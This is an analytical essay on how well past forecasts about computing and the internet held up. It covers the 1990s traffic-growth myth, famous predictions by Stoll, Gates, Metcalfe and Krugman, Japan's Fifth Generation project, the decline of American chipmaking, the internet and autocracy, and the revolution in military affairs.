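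Traffic was a poor guide to revenue because people would pay much more for a mobile call than for the same amount of internet data. American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, less than a tenth of what the internet carried. But mobile companies took in about $49 billion that year, while Coffman and Odlyzko put revenue from internet connections below $25 billion.

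Internet shops had a similar problem. Many investors believed that the first firm into a market would keep it, and Odlyzko suggests that the traffic myth encouraged this belief, since no price seems too high for an early stake in something that grows 16-fold a year. Share prices are very sensitive to how long rapid growth lasts. Profits that grow 50 percent a year for ten years end up 58 times as large, but if the growth stops after five years, they are only 7.6 times as large. An investor who expects ten years of this growth and gets five may pay seven or eight times too much.

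The 1999 *Internet News* article named Amazon and eToys as leaders of online retailing. In March 2001, eToys went bankrupt. Amazon's shares fell more than 90 percent between December 1999 and September 2001, even though its sales were rising, and it later became the largest online retailer in the country. An investor who correctly predicted the growth of online shopping in 1999 would still have had to choose between the two companies, and even one who chose Amazon would have been down most of the money for years.

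### Salesmanship or honest error

Many of these forecasters had something to sell. Inktomi sold products to relieve network congestion, and WorldCom wanted to look like the center of a boom. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that fiber would stay scarce because traffic was doubling every three or four months. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, had recommended Level 3 in 1998, arguing that people would use any amount of capacity. Banks like Grubman's earned fees for raising money for the carriers. Larry Roberts, who had led the ARPANET project and then worked for a maker of network equipment, predicted that traffic would quadruple every year and urged carriers to buy equipment soon, according to eWeek's *The Internet Puzzle*.

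Incentives can't explain why Forrester put the number of users at a third of the true figure, since a firm that sells reports about the internet has little to gain from making it look small. Incentives also don't explain why the traffic claim was correct at first. Traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, and anyone who extended that trend in early 1997 would have made an honest mistake.

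By 1999 it was harder, at least for insiders, to be honestly mistaken. Odlyzko later asked network engineers what they had believed, and *summary on Internet traffic growth History* (Young, 2010) reproduces his account of their replies. Engineers who had joined small firms late in the decade tended to accept the claim because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at large networks were sure it was false, because they could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with them and suppliers told them what equipment UUNET was buying.

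They kept quiet for several reasons. Some didn't want to criticise a member of a small profession in front of outsiders. The carrier Genuity thought that publishing slower growth would make it look as if it were losing customers. Managers found the myth useful when they asked for bigger budgets. AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, and Odlyzko met its managers at the end of 2000 to correct them. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year while traffic on the whole internet doubled, so the company's share was rising quickly. Yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed, partly because appearing to fall behind had helped them argue for more money.

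The difficulty of estimating growth probably explains how the error started, and incentives explain much of why it lasted three years after the data began to contradict it. Competition between forecasters did not correct it either. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated growth at about 200 percent a year, and a joint study by the bank J.P. Morgan and the consultancy McKinsey put it close to 100 percent, but these lower estimates came too late to stop the network construction.

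After the crash, forecasters began to underestimate growth. In *The myth of Internet time*, Odlyzko warned that pessimism could become as unjustified as the earlier optimism. Vint Cerf, an architect of the early internet and by then a senior executive at WorldCom, told Dreazen in 2002 that traffic might grow as little as 40 percent in 2003, even though WorldCom stood to benefit from faster growth. Traffic on American backbones grew by roughly 75 percent that year.

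## Public predictions by enthusiasts and sceptics

Research firms sold most of their internet forecasts to clients, but scientists, business leaders and journalists published predictions that anyone could read. People still quote a handful of these public predictions, usually to show how foolish or farsighted someone was. Larger samples of predictions are a better guide to accuracy, though most cover what the technology would do rather than its effect on the economy.

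### Large samples of predictions

Elon University's database holds more than 4,000 predictions about the internet, made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. The compilers listed 200 well-known internet figures, spent eight months searching books, newspapers and the web for their names, and kept every prediction they found, including those by people not on the list. Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because each wrote a book of predictions. The compilers did not mark predictions right or wrong because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them.

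*Forecasting the Internet*, a smaller assessment by Book and Frontani from 2002, examined 244 predictions about the internet, mainly from the *New York Times*, *Wired* and other publications of 1993 to 1995. It sorted them by speaker, subject and type, using a scheme that the communication scholar Ithiel de Sola Pool had applied to 186 early predictions about the telephone. Some predictions were only about how people would use the technology, for example to read a personalised newspaper, while others were about how society would change as a result. Predictions about uses made up a somewhat larger share for the internet than for the telephone.

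Book and Frontani did not grade the statements because most were worded too loosely to measure. They still concluded that the successful predictions "far outweigh" what the forecasters missed, but gave no count. Their list of omissions is more informative and includes three economic effects. Hardly anyone in the sample expected the internet to become important for advertising, and nobody foresaw the boom in parcel delivery or the financial crisis of the US Postal Service.

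A few statements in the sample included both a number and a date. Vint Cerf predicted in 1994 that the internet would have 300 million users by the end of the decade, which was about right. Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000, more than twice the actual number. Dave Chalk, a technology commentator, expected 5 percent of retail purchases to be online by the end of the decade, a figure that Book and Frontani say he had deliberately kept low. The share was 0.6 percent in late 1999 and reached 5 percent in about 2012.

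### Scoring a list from 1967

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technical experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The top grade was for remarkable predictions that had come true, and the bottom grade was for those that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

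*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found that about 45 percent of the forecasts were right. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them, so they were badly overconfident. But in computing and communications about 80 percent were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

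Luck could account for some of the difference. If computing had an average share of the list, about 9 of its roughly 11 forecasts were right. A single field with a true success rate of 45 percent would do that well about 1.5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of nine such fields would do so is about one in eight.

A second sample makes luck a less likely explanation. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts of military technology from the 1990s, nearly all for 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts for accuracy from 0 to 1. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armor and vehicles.

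Scores like these depend heavily on the judges and the rules. The economist Paul Krugman reviewed the 1967 list in 1998 and counted only about a third of the innovations as achieved. Kott and Perconti accepted a forecast if a working system existed anywhere by the target year. They cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that also required the technology to arrive close to the predicted date. Only 14 percent of the forecasts it assessed for 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

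Neither sample shows whether anyone foresaw the economic effects. One of the best-rated forecasts from 1967, "pervasive business use of computers", would count as correct even if the businesses had gained nothing from them. The samples also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge.

Kahn also made economic forecasts. By Krugman's account, he expected living standards to double by 2000 while people worked 30 hours a week and took 13 weeks of vacation a year. Krugman says this did not come true. American output per person did roughly double between 1967 and 2000, so Kahn was nearly right about average income, though the typical family's income rose much less. He was wrong that people would use the gains to work less, as a full-time job still took about 40 hours a week.

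### Eleven well-known claims

The table below lists the best-known public claims about the economy from the 1990s, and two older or less famous claims about offices. Clifford Stoll was an astronomer known for catching a computer hacker. Robert Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office. Frances Cairncross was a journalist at *The Economist*, Peter Schwartz was a business futurist, and Peter Leyden was an editor at *Wired*.

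| Source and year | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Business Week*, 1975 | Offices will be using less paper | 1980 | Wrong for two more decades |
| Department of Transportation, 1993 | 7.5 to 15 million Americans will telecommute | 2002 | Probably too high |
| Stoll, 1995 | Shopping online will not work without salespeople | None | Wrong |
| Gates, 1995 | People will carry a networked computer the size of a wallet | None | Right |
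| Gates, 1995 | Online markets will remove most friction from commerce | None | Partly right |
| Metcalfe, 1995 | The internet will collapse | 1996 | Wrong |
| Cairncross, 1997 | Distance will stop affecting the cost of communication | None | Right |
| Cairncross, 1997 | Location will stop mattering for most business decisions | None | Mostly wrong so far |
| Schwartz and Leyden, 1997 | The world economy could double every dozen years | 2020 | Far too high |
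| Krugman, 1998 | The internet's growth will slow drastically | None | Wrong |
| Krugman, 1998 | The internet will matter no more to the economy than the fax machine | 2005 | Wrong |

### Shopping without salespeople

Stoll's essay appeared in *Newsweek* on February 27, 1995, under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" The 1995 Blog's *'The Internet? Bah!'* (2015) calls it a cult classic. Stoll mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and said his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He expected little change because there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet and it lacked salespeople.

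Stoll's comparison with the mall may well have been true when he wrote it. But companies were already working on the technical problem of payment, and Amazon opened in July 1995. It also turned out that people would buy books without a salesperson. Stoll later called the essay his "1995 howler", according to Quartz.

Stoll was partly right to doubt the enthusiasts who expected stores to become obsolete. More than 80 percent of American retail sales still took place offline in 2026. He told *Computerworld* in 1995 that someone buying a Toyota Camry would want to talk to a person, and most Americans still buy cars from dealers, partly because state laws protect dealers. Some early enthusiasts also noticed that change was slower than they had expected. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, Charles Firestone of the Aspen Institute recalled that he had expected online commerce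 to hurt local shops more than it had.

Gates took the opposite view in *The Road Ahead* (1995). He predicted "low-friction, low-overhead capitalism", in which buyers would have plentiful information and sellers would deal with them directly at little cost. If he was right, online shops should charge nearly the same price for the same item, because customers can compare prices in seconds.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Smith tested Gates's prediction in *Frictionless Commerce?* (2000), using prices of books and CDs in 1998 and 1999. Online prices were 9 to 16 percent lower than in ordinary shops, as Gates would have expected. But online shops' prices for the same title still differed by an average of 33 percent for books and 25 percent for CDs. Customers paid more at shops they knew and trusted.

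Middlemen did not disappear either. Amazon, Google and Facebook became some of the largest companies in the world by standing between buyers and sellers. In Book and Frontani's sample, only the technology analyst Esther Dyson had predicted this. She expected much of the money to go to trusted intermediaries who would select and guarantee what others sold.

### A pocket computer and a collapse

Gates was more accurate about devices. *The Road Ahead* describes a "wallet PC" that would show messages and schedules, store hundreds of photographs, find its position by satellite and connect wirelessly to a global network. Twelve years later, Apple released the iPhone. Quartz attributes Gates's success to reasoning from the falling size and cost of hardware. However, Gates gave no date, so he would have been right whether the device arrived in 2000 or 2020. The prediction did not help Microsoft sell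 such a device, and the company eventually stopped making phones.

In *InfoWorld* in December 1995, Metcalfe predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", because traffic was growing faster than the network's capacity. There were serious failures in 1996, including a 19-hour outage in August at America Online, which had about 6 million subscribers. But the internet as a whole kept working and growing. At a conference in 1997, Metcalfe blended a copy of the column with liquid and ate it.

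Metcalfe wrongly assumed that the network's capacity would barely grow while demand soared. A few years later, carriers erred in the other direction and built far too much fiber.

### Distance and remote work

In *The Death of Distance* (1997), Cairncross argued that communication would soon cost the same over any distance, and that this would probably be the most important force shaping society in the first half of the twenty-first century. She was right about the cost, since a video call to another continent now costs no more than a local one.

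She also expected companies to put any work done on a screen wherever they found the best combination of skill and price. Some did, and India's exports of software and related services rose from under $2 billion a year in the late 1990s to about $50 billion by 2010. But the most innovative work stayed concentrated; Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, found that ten cities had about 70 percent of American inventors in computer science. Trade in goods did not become less sensitive to distance either. Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head (2008) combined 1,467 estimates from 103 papers and found that 10 percent more distance between two countries reduced their trade by about 9 percent, with no sign that the effect had weakened in recent decades.

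The most direct test of Cairncross's idea is whether people still travel to an office. In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler described the "electronic cottage", a home equipped for office work. Luu, who scored several futurists, found most of Toffler's predictions too vague to judge. In 1993 the US Department of Transportation projected that the number of telecommuters would rise from 2 million in 1992 to between 7.5 and 15 million in 2002. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.4 million employees in 2001 who had an arrangement to be paid for work at home. Many others took work home unpaid or worked for themselves, so the size of the error depends on who counts as a telecommuter.

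The Census Bureau has a longer series, which counts people who mainly work from home.

| Year | Share of US workers |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 2.3% |
| 1990 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 3.3% |
| 2019 | 5.7% |
| 2021 | 17.9% |
| 2023 | 13.8% |

These figures miss people who work from home only one or two days a week. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked from home on about 7 percent of paid workdays in 2019 and about 28 percent in 2023.

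Stoll doubted in 1995 that remote work would replace offices, because workers would be isolated and less loyal without meetings. For 25 years he seemed to be right. The necessary equipment was common long before 2020, when the pandemic forced employers and staff to try remote work all at once. Many found it went better than they had expected. A forecaster who knew exactly when home internet would be fast enough would still have been wrong about when people would use it to work from home.

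### The paperless office

In 1975, *Business Week* quoted Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, who predicted that businesses' use of paper for records and letters would be falling by 1980 and that most records would be electronic by 1990.

Computers at first increased the use of paper, because they made documents easier to produce and printers made them cheap to copy. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that Americans discarded or recycled about 4 million tons of office paper in 1980 and over 7 million in 2000. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper reported in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002) that introducing email raised an organisation's paper use by an average of 40 percent. Hunt and Hunt described the same tendency for word processors in 1986.

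Office paper then declined to about 5 million tons in 2010. When offices emptied in 2020, the number of pages printed worldwide fell by about 14 percent, according to the research firm IDC. Giuliano was eventually right that paper use would fall, but the two decades after 1980 were the best for paper companies.

### The long boom

In July 1997 *Wired* published *The Long Boom*, in which Schwartz and Leyden described 25 years of prosperity driven by computers, biotechnology and open trade. They wrote that growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6 percent a year. The world economy has grown 3 to 4 percent a year, depending on how one converts currencies, a rate that doubles it every 18 to 24 years.

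Schwartz and Leyden were right that billions of people would become better off. The share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, the World Bank's measure of extreme poverty, fell from about three in ten in the late 1990s to fewer than one in ten by 2019. Most of the fall took place in Asia, and Chinese manufacturing probably contributed more to it than American software did.

The article also listed ten developments that could spoil the boom, including a failure of new technology to raise productivity, a worldwide epidemic and several problems in international relations. The list deserves less credit for foresight than readers have since given it. Schwartz and Leyden gave no probabilities, and predicting a boom while listing reasons it might not happen covers most possible outcomes.

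### Krugman and the fax machine

In June 1998 Krugman, who was then at MIT and later won the Nobel prize, predicted in the technology business magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". By 2005 or so, he wrote, it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998) included this among six predictions, and argued that technology had progressed less than people expected.

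Krugman's reasoning began from Metcalfe's law, which states that the number of possible connections in a network rises with the square of its users. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 20 people can form 190. Krugman objected that most of those pairs would never want to talk. This is a reasonable criticism of the formula, but it does not imply that people will stop joining, because a new user needs only a few worthwhile contacts or useful websites. The number of internet users rose about tenfold between the end of 1997 and 2005.

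Krugman also predicted that productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation would probably exceed 3 percent in 1999. Productivity grew about 3 percent in 1998, and inflation in 1999 was 2.2 percent. His underestimate of productivity growth led him to overestimate inflation. He noted that wages were rising by almost 5 percent a year and put underlying productivity growth at 1.5 percent or less, which implied that labor cost per unit of output was rising by about 3.5 percent a year. With productivity growing 3 percent, unit labor cost would rise by only 2 percent, close to the actual rate of inflation.

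He also expected the number of jobs for computer specialists to fall. It fell after the crash of 2000, but then recovered. His prediction of a shortage of raw materials within 20 years was much more accurate. Oil cost less than $15 a barrel for much of 1998 and more than $140 at its peak in 2008. Econlib (2010), an economics website, lists the shortage as the one prediction that came true.

Krugman has given different sources for the fax remark. In Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*, he said it came from a playful magazine piece written as if from the year 2098. Snopes confirms that it came from *Red Herring*, where it appears as an ordinary forecast. In a newsletter 25 years after the article, Krugman gave the correct source and conceded that he had been wrong about the internet petering out. But he argued that the sceptics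 had won the larger argument "hands down", because productivity had grown no faster in those 25 years than in earlier 25-year periods.

This defence addresses a different question from the one Krugman raised in 1998. His prediction was for 2005, just after nine years of fast productivity growth. By Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's figures, information technology added about 0.7 percentage points a year more to growth in those years than it had before 1995. Over nine years, that raised output by about 6.5 percent, or roughly $600 billion a year for American business in 2005. This covers all information technology. Nobody has separated out the internet's contribution or measured the fax machine's, so the literal comparison can't be settled. But in *Chip of Fools*, Krugman (2001) used the fax machine as an example of a gadget that did little or nothing for overall productivity, and by that standard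 his prediction was wrong.

Over the full 25 years, his case is stronger. Growth averaged 1.8 percent a year, with six years at 3.1 percent followed by 19 at about 1.4 percent. That average is slightly above the roughly 1.5 percent of the two decades before the boom and well below the 2.8 percent of the 25 years up to 1974. Anyone who expected the internet to produce growth like that of the postwar decades was wrong.

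But an average growth rate can't show what growth would have been without the technology, and information technology kept adding to growth even in the slow years after 2004. Krugman considers the objection that official figures miss free services such as music on YouTube, and replies that they also missed the benefits of better sanitation and cleaner air. This is a good reply to people who think the internet was a greater advance than earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the internet's economic impact was comparable to the fax machine's.

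### Were devices easier to predict than their effects?

Four of the 11 claims in the table are about the technology itself: what it could do, what it would cost or whether it would keep growing. Two of those were right, Gates's on the pocket computer and Cairncross's on the cost of communication. None of the seven claims about economic effects was fully right. But if both kinds of claim were equally hard to get right, both correct claims would still be about the technology about one time in nine by chance, so this list isn't enough to show whether the technology was easier to predict than its economic effects.

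Better evidence comes from an earlier period. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened, and found that they predicted technological changes significantly more accurately than the effects of those changes. Technical expertise improved accuracy little, if at all.

Gordon Bell ran research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, report that in 1975 he forecast that a shared computer system then costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997. The forecast, which implied a price fall of about 20 percent a year, was accurate. But Bell did not foresee that mass production would cut prices further and allow manufacturers to sell 100 million personal computers a year.

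Part of the difference may come from how people score the two kinds of forecast. They count a forecast of a device as correct whenever the device appears, while an economic forecast usually has to get a size or a date right. Gates's prediction of a wallet PC would have failed if its deadline had been 2000.

Some devices were also hard to predict. Bell and Gray say that Bell's forecasts about software, including speech recognition, tended to be too optimistic, and they wrote in 1997 that everyone expected a useful speech typewriter by the end of the century. Quartz notes that many people in the early 1990s expected virtual reality headsets to be common within a decade. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that systems for linking factory machines fell short of 1980s forecasts, while the internet spread much faster than forecasters had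 expected.

The accuracy of a forecast may depend more on whether its subject follows a steady trend than on whether it is about a machine or the economy. Chip prices followed a steady trend, as did the falling share of clerical and factory jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected to within a fraction of a percentage point for 2000. Remote work and speech recognition changed slowly for decades and then suddenly, and forecasters got the timing of both wrong.

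## Forecasts of national power

In the 1980s and 1990s, officials and scholars also predicted which countries would gain power from computers, and governments spent billions of dollars acting on these predictions. Forecasters who understand the technology can still get such predictions wrong, because rival governments and companies react.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The ministry wanted machines that could hold a conversation, understand speech and pictures, and reason from stored knowledge. Eight electronics firms and two national laboratories sent researchers to the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which opened in Tokyo in April 1982.

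In *The fifth generation* (1984), Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, gave Americans the best-known warning about the project. They predicted that even partial success would give Japan a commanding lead in the world's information business. They reasoned that most workers in rich countries would soon handle information, so machines that made such workers many times more productive would improve nearly every industry. Japan would then sell better manufactured goods as well as better computers. They thought Japan might have an "unequivocal advantage" by the mid-1990s, and urged the United States to adopt a national plan at once. A 1984 newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, went further, suggesting that success could easily make Japan the world's dominant industrial power.

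Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, disagreed in The New York Review of Books in 1983. He wrote that the Japanese would build some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He also pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves reported that some of the Japanese firms had joined only under pressure from MITI and expected an international embarrassment.

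The main project ended around 1992 without meeting many of its goals. It cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). A *New York Times* story from June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. A MITI-appointed committee found the results academically valuable but too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years, according to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994).

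### Why ordinary computers overtook it

An ordinary computer in 1981 carried out small steps one at a time, and a programmer had to specify them. ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine searches for what follows from them. For example, given that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Cara's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Ann is Cara's grandmother without instructions on how to search. With thousands of rules, there are many chains of reasoning to try, and separate processors can try them at the same time, so ICOT designed special hardware for logic programs. One of its machines had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

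Much of the engineering worked. Uchida reports that some programs ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors, and that one of them proved open problems in a branch of algebra. Bibel (1992) called the project an outstanding success in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, though he had shared its founders' vision of logic since 1979. Stevens (1992) agreed in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that ICOT had built a complete computing system on logic. But he found that its special hardware was no faster than general-purpose machines, and that any improvement in ease of use was too small to make people switch.

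Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own figures suggest why the special hardware had no lasting advantage. They wrote that information technology halved in price and doubled in power about every two years. Even if we count only the doubling, a special machine that starts out *k* times as fast as an ordinary one keeps its lead for

2 × log₂(k) years

A tenfold lead lasts about six and a half years, which is shorter than the project. The designers of a special machine can also use newer chips, but they have to redesign the machine each time and recover the cost from a few customers. Makers of ordinary workstations can spread that cost over a huge market.

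ICOT's programs also ran only on ICOT's machines, so hardly anyone else could use them. From 1993 the institute spent another ¥2.6 billion over two years, largely on converting its software to run on standard computers. The converted language performed 3.7 million logical steps a second on one commercial workstation without special hardware.

Faster machines would probably not have been enough anyway. Speech recognition and translation later improved mostly because programs learned from large amounts of data instead of relying on rules written by experts. Machines that could converse freely and interpret pictures came into wide use in the early 2020s, about three decades later than Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected, and the leading companies were American.

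### The American and European response

American computer and chip companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in January 1983. By 1985 it had 21 members and a budget of nearly $70 million. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, proposed a much larger program in *Strategic Computing* (1983), which promised machines with human-like abilities to plan, reason, see and understand speech. The agency planned to demonstrate a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help command an aircraft carrier group. It estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million.

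DARPA's leaders did not believe the warning about Japan. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the program, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and others had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. But Congress was alarmed, and a senior congressional aide told Cooper to spend substantially more than he had asked for. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later said. The size of the American response is therefore poor evidence that informed people believed the forecast.

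Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the program, about two and a half times what Japan's government spent on the project that had helped justify DARPA's. The program did not achieve machine intelligence, and DARPA cancelled or cut back the demonstrations. Its managers turned to building faster computers with many processors and had more success. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later put one of their self-driving vehicles on the road, they used a laptop that had not come from the program.

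Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important mainframe, made a better forecast. In a 1984 report to the Defense Department, he doubted that artificial intelligence was ready for such uses and recommended powerful microcomputers of the kind companies were already producing. His advice appeared in an appendix, after the program had begun.

European governments also responded. Britain's Alvey program cost about £350 million, partly paid by industry. The European Community's ESPRIT program spent about 1.5 billion European currency units in its first phase, half of it from companies. These programs trained many researchers but did not create a European rival to the American computer firms. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a participant in Alvey.

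Roland and Shiman note that the American lead over Japan in artificial intelligence and software grew during the decade, so anyone who saw Strategic Computing as a response to Japan could call it a great success. But Japan's Fifth Generation project failed to win over even Japanese computer companies, and DARPA did not cause that failure.

### The decline of American chipmaking

Forecasts that the United States would lose its chip industry had better evidence, because Japanese firms were overtaking American ones. American companies' share of world chip sales fell from over 55 percent in 1982 to under 40 percent in 1989, while Japan's rose to about half. In 1987 a Defense Department advisory panel warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips. Two years later the government's National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors warned in *A Strategic Industry at Risk* that if the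 industry withered, the country could also lose its lead in computers and telecommunications. The Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara welcomed the prospect of American dependence, suggesting in *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989) that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

The government responded with a trade agreement in 1986 meant to raise the price of Japanese chips and open Japan's market to foreign ones. It also paid about $100 million a year from 1988 to 1996 towards Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, whose members matched the money.

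If the American share had kept falling at its 1980s pace, it would have been about 20 percent by 1996. Instead it was above 40 percent, and American companies had regained first place in 1993. Intel had given up memory chips in the mid-1980s to concentrate on microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, just as sales of personal computers began to grow rapidly. Japanese firms had specialised in memory chips, where Samsung and other Korean companies undercut them.

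Sematech's contribution is uncertain. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that its members cut their own research spending by about 9 percent, which suggests that the consortium made research cheaper by replacing some duplicated work. The estimate doesn't show that Sematech won back any sales.

The larger mistake was to assume that whoever made the chips would dominate computers and everything that ran on them. Memory chips became a cheap standard product that anyone could buy. Microsoft earned high profits from software for computers whose parts came from all over the world, and Google, Amazon and Facebook later did the same with internet services. By the mid-1990s, opinion had reversed so far that Time published *The Failed Miracle*, about what had gone wrong with Japan.

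The pessimists were right that the United States would come to depend on foreign chip factories. The American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 12 percent in 2020, because many American firms design chips and pay factories in Asia to make them. In 2022 Congress provided more than $50 billion, mostly to bring production back. The advisory panel of 1987 predicted this dependence but expected the factories to be Japanese. The most advanced ones are in Taiwan and South Korea, which few of the warnings had mentioned.

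### The internet and autocracy

In March 2000 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to make normal trade relations with China permanent. He argued that trade would bring political change as well as exports, partly because it would spread the internet. He said China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". In openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?*, the media scholar James Curran describes a similar expectation, widespread in the 1990s, that the internet would empower the weak and bring down autocrats. Forecasters inferred this from the technology itself, which was cheap, worldwide and supposedly impossible to control.

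Congress approved the trade bill that year, mainly for economic reasons. Direct spending on the idea was small, with about $50 million going to programs to promote internet freedom abroad from 2008 to 2010. The main harm from the trade policy was the loss of manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports, though Americans also gained cheaper goods.

Clinton was right that the internet would spread. China had about 22 million users at the end of 2000 and over a billion by 2021. But its government learned to control what they saw. It blocks foreign sites, makes users register under their real names and holds companies responsible for what their customers post. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites and later found that censors had removed about 13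 percent of them. The censors left much harsh criticism of officials in place but deleted posts that might lead people to act together, including some that supported the government. This kind of control takes less effort than suppressing all dissent, and it lets leaders read the complaints.

Many forecasters also assumed that people would seek out forbidden news once they could get it, but access alone had little effect in an experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), they gave about 1,800 students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When Chen and Yang also encouraged students to read such sites for a few months, many kept reading afterwards and became more critical of the government.

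The forecast was more accurate in countries with weaker censorship. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). VK had spread first among its founder's fellow students, so some cities gained users early for reasons unrelated to politics. A 10 percent increase in users raised the number of protesters in a city in 2011 by about 19 percent. But VK also raised support for the government, and the protests did not remove the government from power. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that across 116 countries, mobile internet lowered people's approval of their governments only where the state did not censor the internet.

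The Arab uprisings of 2011 are the most famous evidence for the forecast. Protesters used Facebook and mobile phones to organise, and the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt fell within weeks. Curran objected that of the six countries with major uprisings, only Bahrain was among the top five Arab countries for internet and Facebook use, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had a much larger share of their people online and no revolution. The comparison is weakened by the wealth of those two countries, which could spend heavily to keep their citizens content, but it does show that internet access was not enough to cause a revolt. The gains also did not last, since Egypt's army took power in 2013 and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

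### A revolution in military affairs

In the 1990s many American strategists expected a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, computer networks and precise weapons would change war as much as tanks and aircraft had. Admiral William Owens, the second-highest officer in the American military, thought a commander would be able to see nearly everything important in an area 200 miles square. He and the political scientist Joseph Nye predicted in *America's Information Edge* (1996) that the country that best led the information revolution would be the most powerful, and that this would be the United States for the foreseeable future.

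The Gulf War of 1991 had made this view popular. Some analysts had expected thousands of American deaths, but fewer than 150 Americans died in combat, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. But only about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles used were precision weapons. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone could not explain the result. Iraqi troops dug poor positions and posted too few lookouts, which made them much more vulnerable to the new weapons. If he was right, a more skilful enemy would have suffered much less from the same technology.

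The early stages of later wars fitted the forecast. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003. But insurgents then hid among civilians and planted roadside bombs, and about 4,400 American troops died in Iraq over the following years. In Afghanistan, the Taliban fought the much better-equipped American military for twenty years and returned to power in 2021.

The US Army made this mistake in its Future Combat Systems program. It planned a family of light, networked vehicles whose crews would rely on information more than thick armor to avoid being hit. The design made sense against tanks that sensors could find from miles away, but not against bombs buried under the road. The Defense Department cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after spending about $18 billion on the program. It also spent over $40 billion on heavy mine-resistant trucks.

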